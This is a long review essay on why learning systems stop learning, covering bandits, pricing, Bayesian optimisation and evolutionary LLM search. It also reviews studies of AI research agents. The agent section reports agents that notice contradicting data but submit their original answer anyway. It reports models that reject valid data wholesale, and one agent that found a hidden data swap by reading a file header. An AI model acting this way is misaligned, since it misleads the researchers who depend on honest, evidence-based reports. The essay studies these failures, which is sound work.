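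Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, generalised the result. Under broad conditions, the beliefs of an experimenter who discounts future rewards always converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Whether an experimenter following the optimal policy learns everything depends on the problem.

Learning can also stop while the system is still adjusting its experiments. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who knows that one of two demand models is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under model 0 and 0.8 − 0.3p under model 1. The best price is 0.78 under model 0 and 1.33 under model 1. At a price of 1, both models predict a sale half the time, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which model is true.

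A greedy seller charges whatever price looks best given its current belief. When it gives model 1 a probability of 2/3, that price is 1, and its belief stops changing. Harrison and colleagues proved that in linear cases like this one, the belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it. A seller that starts at 0.5 therefore ends either at 0, having correctly settled on model 0, or at 2/3. Since a Bayesian's expected future belief equals its present one, the probability of ending at 2/3 must be 0.5/(2/3), or 75%. The seller gets stuck there every time model 1 is true and half the time when model 0 is true.

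A chemist could stop learning in the same way by gradually moving a reaction's temperature towards the one at which two mechanisms predict the same yield. But greedy policies don't always fail. In a second example, with S-shaped demand curves, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95. The seller learns the truth exponentially fast.

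McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed that a seller with two linear demand models and a continuous range of prices can be trapped without learning which model is right, even under the optimal policy. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extended this to any finite number of hypotheses. In their account, a belief close to the trap leads to nearly uninformative experiments, which slow further movement, so steps towards the trap have more lasting effects than steps away from it. Their result requires a sufficiently impatient experimenter, since a very patient one generally avoids nearly uninformative actions. They also expect such traps to be typical only when each trial has two possible outcomes, such as sale or no sale, because with more outcomes an action would hide every difference between the hypotheses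 only by coincidence.

### What exploration rules guarantee

Few real systems could follow an optimal policy. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) notes that when a decision-maker repeatedly chooses a subset of four or more options of unknown value, the optimal policy is usually impossible to derive algebraically or compute. Designers therefore use simpler rules that keep the system exploring.

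*Forced exploration* reserves some trials for options that look worse. If the system in the first example gives them one use in twenty, a first failure no longer rules out the 70% method permanently. Its successes catch up with its failures after two and a half forced trials on average, or about fifty uses. Because the system never stops testing any option, each estimated success rate converges on the true one. However, the system also keeps using worse options. After it has correctly adopted the 70% method, it still uses the old one 5% of the time and loses one success per hundred uses. Designers can reduce this loss by making forced trials rarer over time.

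Well-aimed forced trials can keep losses very small. In simulations of the linear pricing example, the greedy seller had lost the equivalent of the ideal profit from 27.4 customers after 500 customers, and the loss was still growing steadily. Harrison and colleagues then made the seller charge an experimental price of 0.5 whenever its belief came within 0.3 of the trap. With this rule, the total loss after 2,000 customers was equivalent to the ideal profit from 4.1 customers.

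Under *optimism*, the system assumes an uncertain option is good until trials show otherwise. A standard version, the upper confidence bound, scores an option by its average result plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of uses so far and n is the number of times the system has tried the option. After a single failed trial, at t = 2, the new method scores 0 + 1.18. This is higher than the old method's known 0.5, so the system tries the new method again. A neglected option's bonus grows slowly with t, so the system eventually returns to it.

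*Thompson sampling* draws a success rate at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. After one failure, the new method has a 25% probability of a draw above one half, so the system goes back to it after four uses on average. After ten straight failures, the probability is 1 in 2,048, but it never reaches zero.

Optimism and Thompson sampling both keep the total loss to roughly a multiple of the logarithm of the number of uses when the list of options is fixed and their success rates don't change. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* recounts Lai and Robbins's (1985) theorem that no rule that does reasonably well on every such problem can do better than logarithmic growth. If the new method really works only 30% of the time, such a rule has to try it roughly 12 ln n times in n uses, or about 84 times in the first thousand. The upper confidence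 bound rule described above tries it about 345 times. The greedy rule drops it after two or three trials, but dropping methods that quickly is also why it so often loses the 70% method.

Learning requires larger losses when the options lie on a continuous curve. In *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, Keskin and Zeevi (2014) proved that a seller who knows only that demand is linear must lose revenue of order √T over T periods. If the seller already knows average demand at its existing price, the unavoidable loss falls to order log T. At T = 10,000, √T is 100 and log T is about 9, ignoring constant factors. Measuring one point accurately can therefore greatly reduce the experimentation needed.

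In all these figures, a failed trial counts as a loss, as it would for a shop or a hospital. For a discovery system, though, often only the final answer matters. *Bandit theory, part I* (2016) treats finding the best option as a separate problem with its own methods. A system with that goal can spend its whole budget on informative experiments, including ones it predicts will fail.

### When a wrong model chooses the tests

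So far the true law has been among the hypotheses. That isn't the case for the system described earlier, which can propose only straight lines when the true law is y = x². Suppose it can measure anywhere from 0 to 1. With n measurements whose errors have variance σ², it can estimate the slope with a variance of 4σ²/n by taking half of them at each end of the range. Spacing them evenly gives a variance of about 12σ²/n, so it would need three times as many measurements for the same precision. An efficient experimenter therefore measures only at 0 and 1, where y = x and y = x² agree. These experiments are optimal if the law is a line, but their results can't show that it is a curve.

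Economists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which a false belief agrees with all the data that acting on it produces. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to beliefs that don't fit the data perfectly. In their equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its belief, and its belief is the hypothesis closest to the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence on the data those actions generate. As in Berk's theorem, belief concentrates on the nearest wrong hypothesis, but here the agent's own choices affect which hypothesis is nearest. They proved that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

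In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so the comments have no effect. The instructor, however, assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the comment. Because very good performances are usually followed by worse ones and very bad ones by better ones, she concludes that praise does harm and criticism helps.

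She also dislikes being insincere. Suppose the penalty she feels for an insincere comment is twice the first performance's distance from the average, in standard deviations. She then ends up criticising every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, or about 81% of them. Because she praises only the best 19%, the drop after praise averages 1.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 if she were sincere, so her policy makes praise look more harmful. She already uses both comments regularly, so more experimentation of the same kind won't correct her.

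The instructor could discover her error by checking her model against her records. The model predicts that students who do better the first time also do better the second time, after the same comment, and they don't. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) raises this as an objection to treating such beliefs as stable. If even the best-fitting hypothesis has a positive divergence from the truth, it mispredicts the results of some action that the agent actually takes. The system that measures only at 0 and 1 could not discover its error this way, because its line fits perfectly.

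### Wrong models in automated laboratories

Many automated laboratories choose experiments by *Bayesian optimisation*. They fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far, then pick the next setting by balancing predicted performance against uncertainty. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings give similar results and becomes less certain further from the data. It also needs an assumption about how quickly results can change between settings. If the real response has a sharper peak than the surrogate allows, the system can become confident about settings it has never tried.

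*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a surrogate that is wrong in one region can become overconfident where the system is choosing its next experiments. The first of the main failure modes that *ORTHOBO* (2026) lists is a surrogate of the wrong form, which biases both the predictions and the stated uncertainty. Proofs that Bayesian optimisation finds the best setting usually assume that the surrogate's own settings are known in advance, an assumption that *Wasserstein Barycenter Gaussian Process based Bayesian Optimization* (2025) calls impractical. Estimating them from the data by maximum likelihood, a common choice, can leave the search stuck at a local optimum.

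*Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes this happening in a working laboratory, where a system grew thin films by varying the temperature, the power and the flows of argon and oxygen. Its search became trapped in locally optimal regions. Its developers responded by setting the surrogate's default prediction before each experiment to a random value between the best and worst results so far. A value close to the best result makes unexplored settings look promising, so the system is more likely to try them. The developers also entered the worst value seen so far whenever a film failed to grow. This keeps the search away from hopeless settings, but it could also produce a hot stove effect if a film failed to grow for a reason unrelated to the settings.

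The choice of starting experiments can create a similar problem. *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that when a search starts near the default settings of standard software, the surrogate may become overconfident there and the search may explore too little elsewhere.

### Why the guarantees fail

Exploration rules may not help a system whose model is wrong. Suppose a reaction yields 40% at a low temperature, 90% at a medium one and 50% at a high one, but the system assumes that yield changes in a straight line with temperature. Thompson sampling draws a line at random and picks its highest point, which is always at one end if the line slopes. An optimistic rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated yield, and it also picks an end because uncertainty about a line grows towards the ends of the range.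 Neither rule tries the medium temperature. Forced exploration does try it and records yields of 90%, but the system then fits another straight line and still recommends an end.

If the system kept a separate average for each temperature, with no model linking them, any of the three rules would find the best temperature. That works for three temperatures, but four controls with twenty levels each give 160,000 combinations, and a laboratory can test only a tiny fraction of them. The system needs a model to predict the rest, so any guarantee that it will find the best combination depends on that model.

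A formal repair for optimism and Thompson sampling adds an allowance for the model's error to the uncertainty. The guarantee holds only if the allowance is at least as large as the greatest gap between the true response and the best approximation the model can produce. In the temperature example that gap is 22.5 percentage points, which nobody could calculate without testing the medium temperature. *Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) says the allowance is typically an unknown setting in practice, and tries several values.

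Other repairs reduce the system's confidence. Li and Luo raise the probability of the data to a power between 0 and 1 before updating. With a power of one half, a hundred observations count as fifty, so uncertainty shrinks more slowly. Their analysis also shows that discounting the data too heavily can do harm. Discounting would not help at all in the temperature example, because a straight line still peaks at one end even when the system is less certain about it.

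Methods for designing experiments under a doubtful model have similar limits. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) covers outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are common laboratory problems but different from a missing curve. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents a method that picks the experiment with the best worst case, so its protection depends on which errors the designer has allowed for. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) proposes informative experiments that also represent the conditions where people will use the model and don't magnify its misfit. Of these ideas, representative sampling is the most likely to have put a measurement at the medium temperature.

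A system can recover more easily from bad advice than from a missing hypothesis. *HapBO* (2026) tested optimisers that accept an expert's guess about where the best settings lie. When it deliberately placed that guess at the worst known settings, its own method performed worse at first, then recovered towards the level of methods that had no guess. The guess made the right region look unpromising, but the optimiser could still test that region and represent what it found there.

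## What do AI research agents do with evidence that contradicts them?

An optimiser in an automated laboratory is programmed to update its model after every measurement. A research agent instead uses an LLM that reads each result as text and writes the next step, and nothing guarantees that this step takes the result into account. The agent can therefore obtain a measurement that contradicts its answer and still report that answer, which is an uptake failure.

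Experiments published in 2026 found many cases in which AI research agents gave an answer despite evidence against it, including agents using recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents often noticed the contrary evidence, and sometimes described it in writing, before giving the answer anyway. The headline percentages are easy to misread, however. Some models also make the opposite mistake and reject sound data.

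### Turning transcripts into graphs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In four, including molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure. Three required it to form and test hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden network of resistors. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, fell in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, the newest from September 2025.

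In one run, Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a compound from its NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms are in each kind of position. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured one had three, so the agent wrote that the compound was not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

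To count such cases, Ríos-García and colleagues converted 626 transcripts into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and had to support each label with an exact quotation. It then drew arrows between them, for instance from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicts, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. A program searched the graphs for predefined patterns. In the graph of the NMR run, an arrow links the ester hypothesis to evidence that contradicts it, but no arrow leads from the hypothesis to a revised version.

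| Pattern (% of transcripts) | All | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| No belief ever updated | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Some claim never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

The 68% counts every transcript in which at least one result went unused, even a harmless file listing, so it does not measure how often agents ignored contrary evidence. The rate was higher in the procedural domains (82%) than in those that required hypotheses (60%). Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, had the highest rate, probably in part because it made more tool calls and so had more results to leave unused. An agent that never updates a belief may have been right from the start, and the 26% includes runs in which nothing was refuted.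 The pattern closest to an uptake failure is a contradiction followed by no revised or alternative hypothesis. It appears in 23% of transcripts for Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS.

The labelling may also inflate the failure rates. The labelling model was instructed to leave out uncertain arrows, and a missing arrow makes evidence count as unused. Three experts checked 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they mainly checked the labels and arrows that were present.

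### Editing the data

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each of many individual cells. For every question they chose in advance a statistic that identifies the answer the data support. They then made three further versions of the files:

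- In the *null* version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the evidence intact.
- In the *withdrawn* version, they removed what the answer depends on, for example by deleting a gene.
- In the *reversed* version, they altered the data to support a different option, for example by swapping two genes' values.

They recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also had to clean up the files' metadata, because during development one agent discovered a swap by reading a file name left in a compressed file's header.

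Agents built on five models answered each version in a fresh workspace without web access. The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with only the question and some background, so the data added 12 percentage points.

After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They said in only 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. When the evidence supported another option, they chose it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Chance variation does not explain these results, since answers to the null version matched the originals 98% of the time, as often as answers from repeated runs on the same file did.

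Zhang and Li combine the tests into *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA):

EGA = P[a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′]

Each agent answers using the original data, data with the evidence withdrawn, and data with the evidence reversed to support a different answer. An agent gets credit only if it answers correctly at first, reacts when the evidence is withdrawn, such as by saying that the data cannot support an answer, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed. The Claude agents averaged 41%.

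| Agent (%) | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flags withdrawn evidence | Follows reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 41 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 31 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 31 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 37 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | – | 28 | 67 | 39 |

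Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, was the least accurate and had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. If scoring requires the agent to say so, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%. With only 18 questions, the differences between models are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%.

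### The missing gene

One question asks which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) was used as a marker for endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. PECAM1 stands out in endothelial cells in the original data, and all sixteen runs chose it.

Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the file. Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was absent but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". So did every other agent, and only the three Haiku runs stated that the data could not settle the question. In the reversed version, PECAM1 and PAX7 had swapped values in every cell, so PAX7 now stood out. All three Haiku runs and two of the three GPT-5.6-Terra runs switched to PAX7, while the other eleven runs kept PECAM1. Accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, but EGA is 3 out of 16 because only Haiku's runs passed both tests.

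Nobody could have seen this difference in the runs on the original file. Two agents could write the same code, get the same table and answer PECAM1, even though one would have answered PAX7 if the table had supported it and the other would have answered PECAM1 whatever the table showed. Their transcripts would be identical, so any grader that reads only those transcripts must give them the same score, however carefully it examines the reasoning. Finding out whether an answer depends on the data takes at least one more run, on different data.

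### Was it wrong to keep the answer?

Some agents that fail Zhang and Li's test are reasoning sensibly. With PECAM1 deleted, an agent can still check the other three genes, find that none of them marks endothelial cells, and choose PECAM1 by elimination. That answer uses the data, but it doesn't count towards EGA unless the agent also reports that the evidence is missing. About one in five correct runs fits this pattern. Counting them as evidence-based would raise the Claude agents' figure from 41% to roughly 60%.

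Distrusting a surprising file can also be reasonable. In another question, Zhang and Li edited the data so that the gene RHO appeared active in the retina's cone cells instead of its rod cells. RHO encodes the light-sensitive protein of rods, so Sonnet 5 concluded that the column was mislabelled and answered "rods". If it was 99.9% sure of the biology and one file in a hundred has such an error, then by Bayes' rule the file lowers the odds in favour of rods from 999:1 to about 10:1, and "rods" should remain the answer. The tendon question, about which marker "was used", is also partly about a published study, and swapping columns in a file doesn't change what the researchers did.

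Bayes' rule doesn't justify the agents' behavior in most of these runs, though. An agent that distrusts its data should say so, but in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that would look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, even though an expert would have little reason to suspect an error in those files.

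### Right result, wrong physics

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) gave agents a more open problem than a multiple-choice question, which supplies the possible answers. Using a simulated light detector buried in ice, the agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of the photons each particle produces. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons. The overall spread of arrival times, a tempting alternative, fails to separate the particles when they pass 10 metres from the detector.

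In seven of 28 runs, the agent reached a result that held up in the cases it had tested, but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted. The 28 runs included 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models.

In the instructions for five of the Opus runs, Eulig planted the false claim that electrons have the higher share of early photons. All five agents calculated the share, found the opposite and rejected the claim. But one of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure, arguing that muon light is intrinsically spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It could have caught this error by checking its own table, which gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

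Three of the seven cases fit the description of an uptake failure less well, because the agents never saw the contrary evidence. They measured early light relative to the total duration of each event and concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial flash. The same data show the reverse when early light is measured in nanoseconds, with 37% of muon photons arriving in the first nanosecond against 17% for electrons. The agents had the data in their files but never calculated these figures.

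Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict the result at a distance the agent did not use as support, then comparing that prediction with a simulation at the same distance. This check takes little work and would have caught the other four cases. However, it catches only wrong explanations that give wrong predictions at the distance tested, and Eulig designed it after classifying the runs. The study covers one simulation, and one person classified all the runs, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

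### Too much doubt

In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 203 tasks built from public life-science data. Many tasks contained a trap. In one task, the default setting of a standard program breaks broad regions of the genome into fragments, yet the program runs without an error and returns a result that looks complete.

In 425 evaluations of this kind, agents earned full credit for recognising the problem. In 126 of these (30%), their conclusions did not fully account for it and earned only half credit. The proportion ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

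The tasks also included valid data with the same instructions, and the agents correctly accepted it in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted one valid dataset in eight, while Opus 5 accepted five in eight. An agent can therefore seem good at catching bad data partly because it objects to nearly everything.

For another group of tasks, Huang and colleagues asked each model what it expected before showing it the evidence, and kept only the cases in which the evidence contradicted its answer. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis from the evidence in 92% of these cases, while Astra declined to propose one in every case. Some of the surprising results were real and others had been constructed, so neither approach could be right every time. Astra did follow conflicting evidence in a separate set of tasks on nuclear decay, which suggests that its caution depends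 on the subject. Language models did part of the grading, though people reviewed the scores for hypotheses.

### Why the evidence doesn't get through

Strong prior knowledge is the best-supported explanation for why agents disregard contradictory evidence. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, in both the data and the text. Without the data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With the data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could still do the analysis. With the names hidden, they followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

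Removing the names also removes other cues, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of prior knowledge. Across all 18 questions, agents followed reversals slightly more often when they had answered correctly without data (62%) than when they hadn't (57%), which is the opposite of what one would expect if prior knowledge made them resist the data. Prior knowledge also can't easily explain failures in the hidden resistor networks, where an agent has no textbook answer to recall.

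The answer format explains much of what happens when evidence is missing. Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" and ran the Claude agents again. With the original data, the agents never chose this option and were 97% accurate. With the evidence withdrawn, they chose it in 57% of runs, and credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. Many agents had therefore recognised the gap but had no suitable answer to select. The option helped much less with reversed data, where credit for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%. The agents in Eulig's simulation contradicted their own tables even though they could answer in their own words.

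A third explanation is that developers train models to produce correct final answers, which a model can often do by recall. Scoring encourages this. The benchmark marks every run against the original answer, so when one run follows the reversed evidence and another doesn't, it ranks the first higher only 11% of the time. A language model judge that read a condensed record of the analysis did so 12% of the time. When Zhang and Li told this judge that matching the reference answer was not enough, the figure rose to 83%. Training agents on the benchmark's score would reward them for ignoring the reversed evidence. But these studies did not compare models trained in different ways, so the link to training remains a plausible conjecture.

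### The model or its scaffold?

A research agent consists of a *base model*, the LLM, and a *scaffold*, the code that prompts it, runs its tools and returns the results. Ríos-García and colleagues blame the base model. In their analysis of which runs succeeded, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance. They attribute 41.4% to the base model, although strictly that is the share explained by reasoning ability, as estimated from a separate set of questions.

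Those numbers come from a comparison of only two similar scaffolds. Both run the model in a simple loop, and they differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds that plan ahead, summarise findings or assign a second agent to challenge the first, none of which the study included.

In their other experiment, which gave agents much more help, Ríos-García and colleagues inserted part of an earlier successful run into an agent's history, so that the agent resumed from that point. In machine-learning tasks, one or two good steps were enough to beat the usual success rate. In identifying molecules and ions and in planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. These results don't establish that the agents ignored evidence, because the experiment measured success and an agent can fail these tasks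 for other reasons.

*The Little Scientist* tested a procedure partly meant to make the agent take its results into account. The agent had to fill in a worksheet comparing each result with a numerical prediction it had made beforehand. The complete procedure did worse than repeated independent attempts by the same model and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The version that did best gave the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt. This supports Ríos-García and colleagues, although the task was to write a program for finding DNA patterns, where an automatic score can pick out the best attempt whether or not the agent learns from the others.

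Eulig gave agents a five-step procedure that included challenging their own conclusions. With it, none of five Opus 4.6 runs ended with a contradicted explanation, compared with three of five without it. The procedure also told agents which distances to test, which may explain the improvement. Both Gemini models failed even with the procedure.

Making an agent follow the steps of the scientific method has therefore produced few reliable improvements. Changes outside the model's reasoning look more promising. Zhang and Li more than halved the credit for unsupported answers by adding an answer option, without changing the model, and Eulig's check compares an explanation with a simulation instead of having the model reassess it. So the scaffold may matter more than the 1.5% figure suggests, at least when it changes what an agent can report or which tests its claims must pass.

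### Will better models fix it?

Newer models handle evidence better on several measures. On *DISCERN*'s tasks for verifying an analysis, GPT-4.1 scored 36 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 77. In the older study, Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted hypothesis in 41% of transcripts, two to three times as often as the weaker models. If base models determine most of an agent's behaviour, as Ríos-García and colleagues argue, these gains should continue.

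GLM-5.3 scored lower than its predecessor GLM-5.2 at verifying analyses (66 against 70), although its overall score was higher. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. By July, Epoch AI had found little evidence that the models learn from experience. In November, it found that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks.

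Zhang and Li's experiment with hidden gene names shows why progress could be uneven. With the names hidden, Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence in 100% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 97%, against 83% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. With the names visible, the rates fell to 60% for Opus, 43% for Sonnet and 70% for Haiku. The larger models were better at following evidence when they had no prior answer, but having one lowered their rates more. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so the exact ranking could change.

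A model that knows more will be right more often on questions already answered in the literature, and most benchmarks consist of such questions. On an open question, the model may have no strong expectation to overcome, and the results with hidden names are then encouraging. When a discovery contradicts the literature, as Shechtman's quasicrystals did, the results with visible names are a better guide to how the model will behave.

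## Does running many varied searches prevent early settling?

If one search settles on its first idea, another that started elsewhere may still find a better one. Running many varied searches is the usual remedy for search failure, and it often works. But the searches tend to become alike, and in several large comparisons, elaborate methods of keeping them different did no better than simple ones. Varying the searches also can't supply an observation that all of them lack.

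### How selection removes variety

Selection can make a population uniform within a few generations. In tournament selection, the algorithm fills each place in the next generation by drawing s candidates at random and copying the best of them. Let P be the share of the population that consists of copies of the best candidate. A place goes to something else only if all s draws miss those copies, so on average

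1 − P′ = (1 − P)ˢ

where P′ is the share one generation later. If the population of N candidates starts with a single copy, everything else makes up a share of (1 − 1/N) raised to the power sᵗ after t generations. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, counted the takeover as complete when only one other candidate is left. This takes about

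t = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

generations. With 1,000 candidates and tournaments of two, t is 12.8, or about 13 generations. The copies make up 3% of the population after five generations, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve, so a population can look varied until shortly before it becomes uniform. A larger population gives little protection, since even a million candidates last only 24 generations.

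The formula describes only selection. Mutation and recombination keep adding new candidates, and in a search led by an LLM, the LLM has to supply them. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to test how much variety LLMs supply. They had LLMs mutate a small program 300 times in a row, accepted every valid edit, and counted the distinct *skeletons*, or program structures with the specific actions and directions blanked out.

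The median run visited about 10 skeletons, while a conventional mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, visited about 143. Prompts asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7 skeletons on average, while prompts asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Models also varied their programs more when they reasoned before answering. The test used a tiny programming language, so the figures may not carry over to Python, but they show that an LLM asked for something new may keep returning to the same few designs.

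### Islands

FunSearch, a program search that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, divided its programs among *islands*, populations that evolve separately. At regular intervals, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, also uses islands, which Ishibashi and colleagues describe as its way of addressing premature convergence. Its top-scoring programs migrate between islands from time to time.

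Sudholt's function with two peaks shows why isolation helps. A search that starts from a random string of digits climbs to the lower peak, all-zeros, about half the time. With ten isolated searches, the chance that all of them end there is about 1 in 1,024. This assumes that every search has enough evaluations to finish its climb, but when the total budget is fixed, each of the ten gets only a tenth of it.

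*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on the standard problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each design had 1,000 program evaluations.

| Design | Best sum of radii | Variety of programs |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two islands, frequent migration | 2.425 | 0.48 |
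| Two islands, no migration | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| Hot and cold pools with controlled swaps | 2.546 | 0.78 |

Frequent migration made the two islands nearly identical, and they ended up less varied than a single population. Without migration, the islands stayed different, but neither could build on the other's progress. Both versions did worse than a single population.

The design that did best borrows from a method in statistical physics called parallel tempering. The cold pool selects strictly and refines good programs, while the hot pool selects loosely and explores. If a program in the hot pool is better than one in the cold pool, the two change places. If it is worse, they change places with a probability that shrinks as the gap grows:

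probability = exp(−ξ(β₁ − β₂)(h₂ − h₁))

Here h₁ and h₂ are the errors of the cold and hot programs, β₁ and β₂ are the strictness of selection in each pool, and ξ is a factor the system adjusts to keep the swap rate steady. Good programs therefore reach the cold pool without taking over the hot one. The method also helped find equations from data. In physics problems, its best equation had an accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.28 for isolated islands. In one of two molecule-design tasks, however, isolated pools had the higher average score.

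Other tests suggest that islands help when migration is moderate. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that constructs inputs to machine-learning models. The paper reports that merging the system's islands into a single population reduced performance more than any other change tested. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that migration was crucial to its best results but that too much migration reduced variety.

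### Archives and rewards for novelty

An archive keeps the best candidate of each kind, so that candidates compete only with others like them. The common version, MAP-Elites, sorts them into a grid. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes such a grid for programs that rank search results, with code length on one axis and difference from the rest of the population on the other. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or the program beats the one already there. A long, unusual program can therefore survive with a poor overall score and become the parent of a better one. For the same reason, some researchers keep archives of agents that rewrite their own code.

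The archive's grid preserves only the differences its designers chose to measure. Program length, for example, does not reliably show whether two programs use different ideas. In *CodeEvolve*'s tests, the system beat AlphaEvolve's results only with an archive, and it did best with one that divides the space more flexibly than a regular grid.

A third method rewards candidates for being different. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the direct route to the goal ran into dead ends. Rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search instead ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far its final position was from those of its nearest neighbours, including earlier robots in an archive. It succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, because once robots had explored the dead ends, only reaching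 new parts of the maze earned a reward. But a maze has a limited number of places to go. In a larger space, most novel behaviour is useless, and a search that rewards only novelty can wander indefinitely.

Systems that propose research ideas face a similar conflict between novelty and usefulness. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that when The AI Scientist, a well-known research agent, ran on GPT-5.4, its idea stage produced highly feasible ideas but the least original of any method tested. *IDEAgent* (2026) proposes searching for quality and diversity together, on the grounds that optimising for quality alone yields near-duplicates, while optimising for diversity alone yields many trivial and unsound ideas.

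### Evolving hypotheses in prose

*HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a genetic algorithm to hypotheses written in ordinary language, with the aim of finding existing drugs that might treat 34 types of cancer. An LLM writes six hypotheses from the literature and ranks them by comparing them in pairs. The algorithm selects each parent by taking the higher-ranked of two hypotheses. The LLM then combines two parents or revises one, for example by changing the drug or questioning an assumption, until it has six offspring. The algorithm keeps the best six of the twelve hypotheses and runs for three generations.

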